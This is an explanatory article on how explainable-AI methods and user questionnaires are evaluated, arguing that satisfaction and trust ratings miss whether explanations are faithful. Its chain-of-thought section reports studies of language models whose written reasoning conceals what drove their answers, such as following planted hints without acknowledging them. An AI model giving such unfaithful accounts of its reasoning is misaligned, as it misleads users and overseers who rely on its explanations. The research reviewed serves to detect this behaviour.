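# Explanation satisfaction and trust questionnaires, and why they can miss whether an AI explanation is faithful

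## What makes an explanation satisfying, and what makes it faithful?

Explainable AI is the branch of computer science that tries to give people reasons for the outputs of AI systems. The field exists because most current systems learn their behaviour from data. No programmer writes the rule that turns a loan application into a refusal. The rule lies in a large set of numbers that training has adjusted, and a banker who looked at those numbers would learn nothing from them. Researchers have therefore built methods that produce something readable. For a refused loan, the main forms would look like this:

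- Highlighted inputs, or feature attribution: a chart scores each field of the application by its weight in the decision and marks the highest.
- A counterfactual: "With £5,000 more income, the loan would have gone through."
- Similar examples: the files of past applicants who resemble this one, with the model's decisions on them.
- Written reasons: a sentence or two, usually generated after the decision, that gives the grounds for it.
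- Chain of thought: the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer.

Any of these can be wrong about the model. Suppose a bank's model refuses an applicant because of her postcode, but her letter gives low income as the reason. Her income is low, so the letter looks sensible. Suppose also that people on low incomes mostly live in the postcodes that the model marks down, so a rule based on income matches 80 of every 100 of the model's decisions, even though the model gives income no weight. Only the other 20 applicants, such as a well-paid engineer in a marked-down postcode, would show that the letter is false.

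A letter like this would be a legal problem in the United States, where lenders must send refused applicants the "principal reasons" for the refusal. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) read both the regulation and its purpose as requiring reasons that reflect the real basis of the model's decision.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

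The standard terms come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion paper on systems that process language. Plausibility is "how convincing the interpretation is to humans". Faithfulness, which some papers call fidelity, is how accurately the explanation reflects the reasoning that actually produced the model's output. The bank's letter is plausible but unfaithful. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a faithful explanation reports what the model does with an input, as opposed to what a person would do with it. This contrast helps show why an explanation can so easily be plausible without being faithful. A letter about income sounds right because a human loan officer would look at income.

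Explanation satisfaction is the degree to which users feel that they sufficiently understand the system. Perceived understanding is a person's own rating of how well they understand it. Both reflect an explanation's plausibility rather than its faithfulness, because they depend on what the explanation is like to read and what the reader already expects. A person can report either one without any contact with the model.

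Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in evaluating its faithfulness. They argued that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. This is a little too strong. Someone who could resubmit the application with a different postcode would soon find that the bank's letter was unfaithful, without understanding the model in any depth. But that person would be judging from an experiment on the model, and the applicant has only the letter. The argument seems right for readers in her position, who are also the usual participants in studies of explanations.

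In the same paper, Jacovi and Goldberg warn against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simplifies the model's reasoning and will depart from it on some inputs, so a critic can nearly always find a counterexample. They wanted measures of how faithful an explanation is, which would show when it is faithful enough for a given use. The bank's letter fails even that looser standard, because its one stated reason had no effect on the decision.

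### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Evaluators ask people about trust as well as satisfaction, but researchers use the word "trust" loosely. In *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review in *Human Factors*, Lee and See defined trust as an attitude, namely a person's expectation that an agent, which may be a machine, will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Reliance is the behaviour of following the system or leaving it in charge. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it, because an operator may trust an automatic controller and still have no time to switch it on. According to *Trust Us*, Lee and See's definition is still one of the two that AI researchers cite most. The other defines trust as an intention, a willingness to make oneself vulnerable.

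Trustworthiness is how far a system deserves trust, whatever people feel about it. Lee and See used the term "calibration" for the match between a person's trust and the system's true capabilities. Trust that exceeds those capabilities is overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is distrust. In one of their examples of overtrust, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left the ship under the control of a faulty navigation system for 24 hours, until it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators showed distrust by rejecting automated controllers that could have helped them.

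A high trust score is therefore a good result only if the system deserves that trust. If the bank's letter makes the applicant trust a model that sorts people by postcode more than she did before, her trust has become less well calibrated, but a questionnaire that measures only the increase would make the letter look successful.

### Three families of evaluation

Researchers evaluate explanations by asking people to rate their satisfaction, understanding and trust, by testing what people can do with the explanations, or by taking measurements on the model without involving people. The tests cover simulatability, meaning how well someone predicts the model's outputs after seeing explanations, and appropriate reliance, meaning following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell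 Us?*, reviewed a literature that divides roughly this way. They described user studies as the current gold standard, and reported that subjective and objective measures taken from people can contradict each other. They also argued that the method that generates an explanation needs its own, mostly algorithmic, validation, separate from any study of how users respond to the explanation.

The loan letter could score differently on each family of measures. The applicant may give it the highest satisfaction rating. Someone who uses the letter to predict the model's decisions will get 80 of 100 right. An engineer who changes the income field and reruns the model will find that the output stays the same.

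Good user performance does not show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to accept answers whose highlights look sensible, and would do better at their task, even though the highlights have no connection with how the model reached any answer.

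### Deletion tests

For highlighted inputs, the usual measurement without people is a deletion test. The tester removes the inputs that the explanation marks as important, runs the model again and records how far its score for the original output falls. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for models that process text, uses two versions. Write s(x) for the model's score on the full input and R for the marked inputs:

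- comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R), where a large value counts as faithful;
- sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone), where a small value counts as faithful.

Suppose the loan model gives the refusal a score of 0.90. Blanking the income field leaves the score at 0.90, so an explanation that marks income has a comprehensiveness of 0. Blanking the postcode lowers the score to 0.30, so an explanation that marks the postcode has a comprehensiveness of 0.60. When every field except income is blanked, the score is 0.28, which gives a sufficiency of 0.62. When only the postcode is kept, the score is 0.87, which gives a sufficiency of 0.03. Both measures favour the explanation that marks the postcode. For images, *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a test in which testers blank the most important pixels a few at a time, plot the falling score as a curve and use the area under it as the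 result.

One known weakness of the test is that an application with no postcode is unlike anything in the training data, so the score may change for that reason alone. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) traces this objection to an earlier method, ROAR, which retrains the model on the reduced inputs to separate an input's importance from the effect of the data looking unusual without it.

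Developers can also inflate the scores. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) altered models so that they behave differently when words are missing. On one set of medical texts, this raised the comprehensiveness score of randomly chosen words from 0.05 to 0.65, even though those words explained the model no better than before. The model's accuracy score stayed at 58.2.

Deletion measures can also disagree with each other. If the model could read the neighbourhood from either the postcode or the street name, an explanation that marks only the postcode would do well on sufficiency but badly on comprehensiveness, because the model could still use the street name after the postcode was deleted. Shanklin and colleagues showed that comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a third measure, infidelity, can each rank the same pair of explanations in the opposite order from the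 others. (Infidelity is the average squared difference between the change in score that the explanation's weights predict and the actual change.) In their view, "accurately represents the model" leaves choices open, such as which altered inputs to compare, and an evaluator has to justify those choices for the case at hand. So any single faithfulness score is less authoritative than it looks, although the bank's letter fails on any reasonable choice.

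Replacing an input with a realistic alternative avoids some of the unnaturalness of leaving it blank. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to language models. Google's Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", without changing the arithmetic, the error appeared in 1 of 30. This is good evidence that the names misled the model. The researchers also had an AI agent write a full explanation of each such behaviour, but they did not use these explanations as ground truth because many of them, though compelling, were probably partly wrong. They noted that the true causes of a model's behaviour are usually unknown.

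A cruder check, dating from 2018, can rule out an explanation method altogether. The tester scrambles the model's learned weights and runs the method again. If the explanation stays the same, it cannot have depended on what the model learned. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites this check as an example of a test that an explanation can fail.

### Hint tests for chain of thought

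A chain of thought is unusually persuasive because it reads like a record of the reasoning, and it has no highlighted fields to delete as a test. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a model that was given a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a worked solution, but analysis of its internals showed that it had worked backwards from the hint, producing an intermediate value of 0.8 because it would lead to 4.

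Researchers use hint tests to find such cases in bulk. In one of the larger tests, *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) studied 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one that pointed to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it. When a model switched to the hinted option, an AI judge read its chain of thought and decided whether it acknowledged the hint as a basis for the answer. The faithfulness rate is the share of these switched answers with such an acknowledgement.

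Across 10,276 switched answers the rate was 69.7%. Young also scored the same cases with a second procedure, a keyword search backed by a panel of three AI judges, and got 82.6%. For individual models the gap is sometimes much wider:

| Model | Keywords and panel | Single AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6% | 89.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 74.8% |
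| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 66.5% | 56.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1% | 39.7% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models under one procedure and seventh under the other. Acknowledgement rates also vary with the kind of hint. By the single judge's count, the chain of thought acknowledged 79.4% of hints framed as stolen answers but only 35.5% of those framed as the model's own earlier choice. In an earlier test by Chen and colleagues in 2025, the rate was 39% for DeepSeek-R1 and 25% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Young attributes the higher figure for DeepSeek-R1 in the later test to more explicit hints, a possible change in the model served and a more lenient judge. The percentages therefore depend on the test as well as the model, but in every version of the test, a substantial number of influential hints went unacknowledged.

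In a side result, Young used a keyword search and found the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. The search is rough, but a study participant who sees only the final answer would be rating a much less complete account than the reasoning text. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2025) ran over 9,000 test cases on 11 models and found that they almost never mentioned hints unprompted but reported noticing them when asked.

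Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A short text has to leave things out, and many chains of thought that fail the hint test (more than half, for some models) pass other tests of faithfulness. They are right to distinguish the two. If the loan model used both income and postcode, a letter that mentioned only income would be incomplete, whereas the letter in the example gives a reason that played no part in the decision. A hint test cannot tell these faults apart. But for an applicant who wants to contest the decision, leaving out the deciding factor may do as much harm as inventing one.

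Planted hints are also artificial. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) instead asked models 4,834 pairs of reversed questions. When asked whether the Ajay River in India lies south of the Salar de Arizaro in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no, arguing that the two are in different hemispheres. Asked the reverse, it often answered no again, this time arguing that "south of" means little across continents. Each argument reads well alone, but the answers contradict each other. The researchers flagged a pair as unfaithful only when the contradiction was systematic and matched a general lean towards yes or no. That happened for 13.49% of pairs with GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, but for only 0.37% with DeepSeek-R1, 0.14% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its thinking mode.

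These low rates are compatible with the 25% that Chen and colleagues reported for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The failure rate for reversed questions is a share of all pairs, most of which give the model no reason to go wrong, while the hint test includes only answers that a hint has already changed. Arcuschin and colleagues add that this kind of consistency is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

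Other tests intervene on the reasoning text itself. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) cut chains of thought short after each sentence to see when the answer stopped changing. Any text after that point was probably written after the conclusion was settled. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of each step by having the model finish its answer many times from just before and just after it. In one geometry problem, two self-checking remarks read almost the same, but the first left the probability of the final answer unchanged and the second raised it from about 52% to about 94%. Capable AI judges that read only the text identified the important steps better than a simple baseline did, but fell well short of what the measurements would have allowed.

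All these tests require access to the model, many reruns and a decision about what to alter. A questionnaire takes a few minutes of a participant's time and works on any kind of explanation, which is much of its appeal. The loan applicant can say at once whether the letter satisfied her. But answers like hers can stand in for a test on the model only if people's ratings track faithfulness, and not just how convincing the letter is.

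## What do the questionnaires ask, and what were they validated against?

People's ratings can reflect how faithful an explanation is only if the questionnaire touches on faithfulness and respondents can judge it. The refused loan applicant is a good test case because her letter is clear and sensible but gives her low income as the reason for a decision that was based on her postcode.

### The Explanation Satisfaction Scale

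Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues proposed the Explanation Satisfaction Scale in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), and many researchers have since adopted it. Respondents rate eight statements from 1 ("I disagree strongly") to 5 ("I agree strongly"), so totals run from 8 to 40. The same four researchers published a revised version in *Measures for explainable AI* (2023). The table below shortens each item and adds what the loan applicant could judge if a researcher gave her the scale along with the letter.

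| Item in 2018 | 2023 version | What the applicant could judge |
|---|---|---|
| From the explanation, I understand how the tool works | "understand" becomes "know" | That she has a clear account, though not that the account is true |
| It is satisfying | Same | Her own feeling |
| It has sufficient detail | Same | Whether she wants more, though not that the postcode is missing |
| It seems complete | Same | How it seems |
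| It tells me how to use the tool | Same | Whether the letter suggests a next step, such as earning more |
| It is useful to my goals | Same | Little, until she has raised her income and applied again |
| It shows me how accurate the tool is | Same | Whether the letter mentions an error rate |
| It lets me judge when to trust the tool and when not to | Removed | Little, unless she sees cases that the model got wrong |

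No item measures whether the explanation is true of the model. The first comes closest, especially in its 2023 wording, because nobody can know how a tool works from a false account of it. The applicant would still agree with the item in good faith, since the letter contains a definite explanation and she has no reason to doubt it. Her answer would be valid for the scale's purpose, because Hoffman and colleagues built it to record whether users feel that they understand the system, and she does feel that. A researcher would be wrong to report her answer as a sign that the letter describes the model well.

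Answers to the items on detail and completeness depend on what the reader expects. A letter listing income, existing debts and length of employment would probably seem more complete to the applicant than one listing income alone, even if the model used none of the three. The items on use and goals could catch a false explanation, because false advice eventually fails. If she earns more, applies again and is refused again, she will rate the letter lower. A study that collects her answers right after she reads the letter will not record that lower rating.

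The item removed in 2023 was the only one about telling the tool's good outputs from its bad ones. The revised article still lists trustworthiness among the attributes of a satisfying explanation, but has no item for it. Removing the item lowered the maximum total from 40 to 35, and later work has confused the two versions. For example, *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) describes the scale as having eight items but prints seven, in the 2023 wording.

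Hoffman and colleagues wrote a companion to the scale, the Explanation Goodness Checklist, for independent researchers to fill in before any user sees the explanations. These researchers might have access to the model, so the checklist could have included a question about faithfulness, but it doesn't. Its seven yes-or-no questions cover nearly the same topics as the users' scale, including whether the explanation is satisfying, and the question about accuracy concerns the tool. An independent expert could therefore answer "yes" to all seven questions about the bank's letter without running the model.

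### The theory behind the scale

Hoffman and colleagues measured satisfaction because, in their model of how explaining works, a good and satisfying explanation helps the user form a good mental model (an understanding of the system). A good mental model then leads to appropriate trust and better performance with the AI. If every step held, a high satisfaction score would be an early, easily collected sign of better decisions later.

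They presented these steps as hypotheses, and in 2023 they called the model "deficient for a variety of reasons" as an account of psychology. The bank's letter is a counterexample to the first step, because it satisfies the applicant but gives her a bad mental model. *Measures for explainable AI* warns, as part of its definition of satisfaction, that a person may report feeling satisfied "when in fact their understanding is piecemeal or flawed". Both versions also note that people overestimate how well they understand complex systems, and that an explanation can reinforce a flawed mental model.

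For these reasons they never recommended the satisfaction scale as a complete evaluation. They wanted researchers to examine mental models separately, for example by asking users to predict the AI's next output, draw a diagram of how it works or find planted errors in an explanation. They also advised using more than one of these methods, because the results can differ. In one study they cite, people who drew adequate diagrams were no better at predicting the system.

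Hoffman and colleagues' warning mostly concerns readers who misunderstand, but the loan applicant has understood her letter perfectly. One of their proposed scoring methods would not detect the problem. The researcher breaks an expert's explanation into separate claims and counts how many the user can reproduce. Hoffman and colleagues remark that an explanation system could just as easily have generated the expert's text in their example. If the researcher used a system-generated text as the standard, the applicant would get full marks for repeating that the bank refused her because of her income.

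### The XAI Trust Scale

The same two papers contain a trust questionnaire, also with eight items and the same five-point format ("XAI" is the usual abbreviation of "explainable AI"). In shortened form, the respondent rates these statements:

1. I am confident in the tool and feel that it works well.
2. Its outputs are very predictable.
3. It is very reliable, and "I can count on it to be correct all the time".
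4. Relying on it feels safe, because its answers will be right.
5. It is efficient, in that it works very quickly.
6. I am wary of it.
7. It can do the task better than a novice human.
8. I like using it for decision making.

The 2023 article describes this as a measure of the user's trust in machine-generated explanations, but all eight items are about the tool and none mentions an explanation. Someone who has used a tool for months and seen how its decisions turned out could give informed answers to several of them, and Hoffman and colleagues state that the scale assumes considerable experience. From that experience, the person would learn how often the tool is right, but not why it gives the answers it does. A tool can be right most of the time even if its explanations never give the real reasons for its answers.

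The third item also gives higher scores to people who trust a tool too much. Suppose a loan officer uses a tool that is right in 90 of 100 cases, and she has learned that most of the errors involve self-employed applicants. Her trust is well calibrated in Lee and See's sense. She should disagree that the tool is correct all the time and agree that she is wary of it when an applicant is self-employed. A colleague who believes that the tool never errs will give the third item a 5 and report no wariness. The colleague gets a higher trust score but is more likely to approve a bad loan.

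In the text accompanying the scale, Hoffman and colleagues insist that users should know when to mistrust a system as well as when to trust it, and that any trust measure must be sensitive to mistrust. But only item 6 measures mistrust, and only of the tool as a whole. The 2018 appendix also gives item 6 the same scoring key as the other items, with 5 for strong agreement, so a researcher who simply adds up the scores would count wariness as trust.

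In 2018 the four researchers argued that the scale must be reliable because most of its items overlap with those of older, tested trust scales, and they assumed its content validity for the same reason. They gave no data on the new combination of items. Wijekoon, Wiratunga and colleagues (2024), in *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality*, later pointed out that scales assembled this way depend on the quality of the originals. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, collected data on the 2018 scale but published the results only in a supplement to their study of an older trust scale.

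### Older trust scales

That older scale, by Jian, Bisantz and Drury, dates from 2000 and was written for automation in general. According to Scharowski and colleagues, it is by far the most frequently used trust questionnaire in research on people and AI. Five of its 12 items are about whether the system is deceptive or underhanded or will do harm, and whether the respondent is suspicious or wary of it. The other seven are about confidence, security, integrity, dependability, reliability, trust and familiarity.

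The item on deception misses false explanations that the respondent believes, because she can report only what she suspects. The applicant misled by the bank's letter would probably not call the bank's model deceptive, so her answer would count as low distrust.

Moritz Körber's Trust in Automation questionnaire (2018) has subscales for trust and related factors. Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Without Code*, adapted four of them: familiarity with similar systems, predictability, the general tendency to trust machines, and confidence in automation. One of their ten items, "I usually tend to trust automated systems", describes the respondent, so the answer should be the same whatever the explanation is like. Three others are about whether, after receiving explanations, the respondent feels confident relying on the outputs, is inclined to delegate decisions to the system,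 and finds it easier to decide when to trust it. All three presuppose that the explanation is a sound basis for these attitudes. None lets the respondent report that the explanation might be false, and she would rarely be able to tell.

### The System Causability Scale

The System Causability Scale, which Holzinger and colleagues introduced in *Measuring the Quality of Explanations* in 2020, looks more promising. Its name suggests a measure of whether the explanation gives the right causes. Its purpose is to determine quickly whether an explanation, or the interface that presents it, suits its intended use, and the examples come from medicine. Several of its ten items are about convenience, such as whether explanations arrived in good time and whether the user could change the level of detail. Three are closer to the question of truth:

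- whether the data included all relevant known causal factors, with sufficient precision;
- whether the explanations helped the user to understand causality;
- whether the user found no inconsistencies between explanations.

The first two items are mainly about causes in the world. An earlier paper, *Causability and explainability of artificial intelligence in medicine*, sets out the underlying idea with questions such as whether a patient will be cured if a doctor recommends a certain treatment. A doctor can judge whether an explanation of heart risk names the known causes of heart disease, but she cannot tell from the explanation whether the model used them. If the model had learned to predict risk from the hospital where a scan was taken, an explanation that listed blood pressure and smoking would still satisfy her on the first item, because it fits medical knowledge even though it misdescribes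 how the model made its prediction.

The item on inconsistencies is better, because users can notice when two explanations contradict each other, and a contradiction is evidence that at least one of them is wrong. But consistent explanations can also be wrong. A bank that blamed low income in every letter would be consistent, whatever its actual reasons. Holzinger and colleagues illustrated the scale by having one doctor apply it to the Framingham Risk Tool, a long-established calculator of heart-disease risk. Wijekoon and colleagues describe the scale's validation as limited to one small pilot study in medicine.

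### The XEQ Scale

Wijekoon and colleagues developed the XEQ (XAI Experience Quality) Scale for explanations that unfold over several steps, as when a user questions a chatbot about a decision. They group its 18 items under learning, utility, fulfilment and engagement. Respondents rate, among other things, whether the information was clear, whether the explanations were consistent, whether the experience improved their understanding of how the AI works, and whether it answered all of their "explanation needs".

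Again, no item asks whether the explanations were true of the model, partly because of how the researchers assembled the scale. They started with 33 items from earlier questionnaires: seven from Hoffman and colleagues' checklist, eight each from the satisfaction and trust scales, and ten from the System Causability Scale. They then wrote seven more about interaction, merged duplicates to leave 32, and used expert ratings to cut these to 18. None of the source questionnaires asked about faithfulness, and neither did the new items, so the experts had no items on it to choose from.

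An honest explanation would score lower on some of the items. Suppose the bank sent a corrected letter saying that the model counts the applicant's postcode against her. She would have good reason to give low marks to "I am confident about using the AI system", and to the items on building trust and on showing that the system performs well. If she had expected the bank to look at her finances, the letter would also score low on the item about matching her expectations. On these four items alone, the corrected letter could lose 16 of the 90 available points.

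Other researchers write their own items for perceived understanding. *Impact of gist intervention on automated system interpretability and user decision making* includes the item "I can explain how the system generated its output". The applicant could agree and then give a fluent explanation about income. The item would be informative if the researcher asked her for the explanation and compared it with what the model did, but that would turn the rating into a test.

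### Two uses from 2026

Abarca and colleagues used the eight-item satisfaction scale to evaluate an explanation module in DashAI, free software for training AI models without writing code. Ten novices and ten experts worked with three kinds of charts showing which inputs mattered to a model. Novices tended to rate the explanations higher than experts did, but with only 20 people the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.082). Experts were more critical of the explanations' detail and completeness.

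Participants gave a median rating of 5, the highest possible, to the item on whether the explanations show how accurate the model is. One of the three chart types ranks inputs by how much worse the model does without them, and the other two show how inputs change its outputs. None is designed to show how often a model is right, so the rating does not seem to describe the charts. Participants had looked at the models' results earlier in the session and may have relied on that knowledge, or they may have felt well informed in general and rated the item accordingly.

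Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, count persuasiveness as one of six dimensions of explanation quality. They asked 166 people to compare two ways of explaining why an AI had labelled a product review genuine or fake: highlighted words in the review and a short text by ChatGPT. For persuasiveness, participants judged which explanation had convinced them more that the review was (or was not) fake, and which had influenced their opinion more. On a scale from −2 to +2, where positive numbers favour the text, persuasiveness averaged 1.04, satisfaction 1.33 and trust 1.22.

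The researchers designed the texts to appeal in this way. They interviewed ten people about how they recognise fake reviews, then instructed ChatGPT to reason from those cues. In a second instruction, they asked it for a "convincing, trustworthy explanation in simple language". They say they did not aim to reproduce the classifier's internal logic, and they list the lack of any faithfulness check as a limitation of the study. The two explanations also concerned different classifiers, since the highlighted words came from a separately trained model and ChatGPT had classified the reviews itself.

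Naveed and colleagues defend this approach by arguing that faithfulness is neither necessary nor sufficient for helping people make sense of a decision. This argument has some merit for a shopper who wants to judge a review. One of the texts pointed out that the reviewer claimed to have bought the same product as a Christmas present for a daughter and a birthday present for a son. The shopper can check this against the review and decide whether it is suspicious, but she cannot check whether it made the AI label the review as fake. Yet one understandability item asks which explanation made "the AI's decision-making process more transparent", and participants strongly preferred the texts on that dimension.

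### Content ratings and Cronbach's alpha

A questionnaire has construct validity if it measures what it is said to measure. The simplest check is to read the items and see whether they refer to it. Some published uses fail even this check. *Measuring the Usability and Quality of Explanations*, a 2022 evaluation of a web tool for predicting the course of tongue cancer, derives "fidelity" from two items of the System Usability Scale, a general questionnaire about software. About 91% of respondents agreed with one of these items, "I thought the web-based tool was easy to use", which measures ease of use rather than fidelity.

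Hoffman and colleagues first assessed the satisfaction scale's content validity, which is whether its items cover what the scale is meant to measure. At a meeting of explainable-AI researchers sponsored by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, 35 practitioners rated each of nine draft items as essential for measuring explanation satisfaction, useful but not essential, or not necessary. Most of the practitioners were computer scientists, engineers or research managers, and three identified themselves as psychologists.

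The researchers turned these votes into a ratio from −1 to +1, where 0 means that half the raters approved of an item. The averages were 0.60 for computer scientists, 0.57 for a group labelled "Others", and 0.43 both for people with doctorates and for those who called themselves researchers. Hoffman and colleagues cite 0.50 as the minimum, so two of the four averages fall below it. They argue that positive values are good enough with a fairly large panel. This argument has some merit, because a large panel is less likely to agree by chance and so needs a smaller majority. But their ratios are higher than the original 1975 method would give, because that method counts only "essential" votes and they also counted "useful" ones.

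After the ratings, they dropped an item on whether the explanation contains irrelevant details, which many raters found confusing. It was the only item on which agreement counted against the explanation. All eight remaining statements are favourable, so a respondent who tends to agree with any statement will score high on satisfaction. The panel's task was to decide which items belong to satisfaction, so even unanimous approval would not have shown whether satisfied people had received a faithful explanation.

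The next figure is Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how far the answers to different items rise and fall together. Researchers usually accept values above 0.7, and Hoffman and colleagues report 0.86. If the items vary by similar amounts, alpha follows from the number of items k and their average correlation r:

α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Hoffman and colleagues report an alpha of 0.86 for the eight items and an average correlation between items of 0.71. These figures are inconsistent, since an alpha of 0.86 implies an average correlation of about 0.43, and a correlation of 0.71 would give an alpha of about 0.95. Readers cannot tell from the paper which figure is wrong. Hoffman and colleagues also do not state whose answers they used. The only ratings they describe before that point are practitioners' votes on which items to keep, so the alpha may not come from people rating an explanation.

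Later studies report somewhat lower alphas, 0.74 for Abarca and colleagues and 0.746 in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*. These values are acceptable, so the scale does seem to measure something fairly coherent, but alpha cannot show what it measures. If 100 applicants received false letters of varying polish, and each gave similar marks on all eight items according to how polished her letter was, alpha would be high.

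### Good and bad explanations of cruise control

Hoffman and colleagues then tested whether the scale separates good explanations from bad ones. They called this discriminant validity, a term that more often means that a scale is distinct from scales for other things. They prepared explanations of how cruise control works, how computers predict hurricanes and how mobile phones find directions. A few experts wrote the good versions, and the researchers wrote the bad ones, which were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some incorrect statements. Eight volunteers rated the explanations with the scale. All were students or junior researchers at the institute where two of the four authors worked.

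Good explanations averaged 42.75 and bad ones 30.00. Several of the published figures cannot be right as they stand:

- Eight items with a maximum of 5 each allow a total of at most 40, so an average of 42.75 is impossible. It would be possible on the nine-item draft, where the maximum is 45.
- The paper reports F(1,6) = .455 with p < .08. (F compares the difference between conditions with the variation left over.) An F of 0.455 corresponds to a p of about 0.52, which would mean no detectable difference. An F of 4.55 gives about 0.077, so a decimal point has probably slipped.
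- The analysis has two objects to be explained, but the paper describes three.

The reported effect size of 1.5 is consistent with the means and standard deviations, which supports the idea that the F value is a misprint. Even if it is, the result misses the usual threshold of p < 0.05. If the volunteers used the nine-item draft, they rated the explanations on a different scale from the published one. The draft included the item on irrelevant details, and explanations deliberately padded with such details would almost inevitably score worse on it.

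Even with corrected figures, the test would not be evidence about faithfulness. The bad explanations differed from the good ones in several ways, so nobody can tell which difference lowered the ratings. The bad explanations also have different flaws. The one for phone directions is mostly true but lacks detail: phones have accurate maps, detect their location and calculate the shortest route. The one for hurricane forecasts is fluent but wrong: computers look up the paths of past storms in a database. The one for cruise control is full of jargon, including a "bidirectional screw-drive electric motor".

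Much of the cruise-control text is not clearly wrong. Elsewhere in the same paper, Hoffman and colleagues give a sample expert explanation, in which a control unit reads the car's speed from a magnet on the drive shaft and controls an electric motor connected to the accelerator linkage. The bad version contains both statements in more difficult language, so a volunteer who marked it down may just have found it hard to read.

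Unlike users of an AI system, the volunteers could also compare the explanations with what they already knew, because cruise control and phone navigation are familiar. Someone who has driven with cruise control may doubt an explanation that says it works by changing gear. The loan applicant has no such knowledge of the bank's model, and any expectations she has favour the false letter. The scale is also meant for people who have worked with an AI system, but the test did not include one.

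To isolate faithfulness, a researcher would have to keep an explanation's length, style and plausibility fixed and change only whether it matches the system, as some later experiments do. Hoffman and colleagues concluded in 2018 that their results "show that the ES scale is valid", but in the 2023 article they leave out these figures, describe their own evaluations as small-scale and call for further psychometric research.

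### The XEQ validation

Wijekoon and colleagues ran a much larger test of the same kind. First, 13 experts in explainable AI rated the relevance of the items. On average, 88% of the experts found a retained item relevant, just under the target of 90%. All 13 agreed on only four of the 18 items (22%), far below the target of 80%, though the researchers note that earlier work treats meeting either target as sufficient.

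They then wrote good and bad versions of two conversations, one with a chatbot that recommends university courses and one with a system that assesses welfare applications. Each of the 238 participants rated one version. Alpha was 0.956. The good versions averaged 70.96 out of 90 and the bad ones 57.97. When 35 of the participants repeated the questionnaire four weeks later, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.76, which suggests the ratings are fairly stable.

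The difference between good and bad versions is almost certainly real, but probably smaller than the paper's reported effect size of 1.76. The paper's t-test on the two groups (p = 1.13 × 10⁻⁹) implies an effect size of about 0.8. The smaller figure also fits better with the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on people's answers, which correctly identified the version they had seen only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

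Unlike Hoffman and colleagues, these researchers specified what was wrong with the bad versions. The explanations lacked variety, did not match what the user wanted to know or already knew, and did little to encourage engagement. The researchers did not list falsehood among the flaws, so the test shows that XEQ scores respond to how well a conversation suits its user. They could easily have added a third version in which a friendly and varied conversation gave invented reasons, because the course chatbot follows explicit rules and its real reasons are known. Given the questionnaire's content, there is little reason to expect that such a version would have scored low.

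### Ratings that move together

Researchers often report satisfaction, understanding and trust as separate results. Naveed and colleagues tested whether their participants' answers supported this separation. After adjustment for measurement error, satisfaction and understandability correlated at about 0.99, and trust and decision support at about 0.96. Under a standard criterion, two scales count as distinct only if their correlation is lower than a measure of how closely each scale's own items are related. That measure was 0.87 for satisfaction and 0.84 for understandability, so these two scales did not count as distinct. Only mental effort was clearly distinct from the other scales.

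The researchers suggest a halo effect, in which one overall impression influences every answer, and they warn against reading much into differences between the dimensions. Their format may have encouraged this, because participants gave every answer as a preference between the same two explanations. Self-ratings do not always overlap like this. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) tested explanations meant to steer people towards greener products and hotels, and its scales for the clarity of an explanation, satisfaction with the choice and difficulty of choosing all passed the same criterion.

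When ratings of satisfaction, understanding and trust do merge, a study that reports gains in all three may have measured the same gain three times. This matters for faithfulness because agreement between the scales can look like independent confirmation. If the applicant likes her letter and therefore reports that she understands and trusts the model, those two answers add almost nothing to her satisfaction rating.

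### Testing the Jian scale on AI

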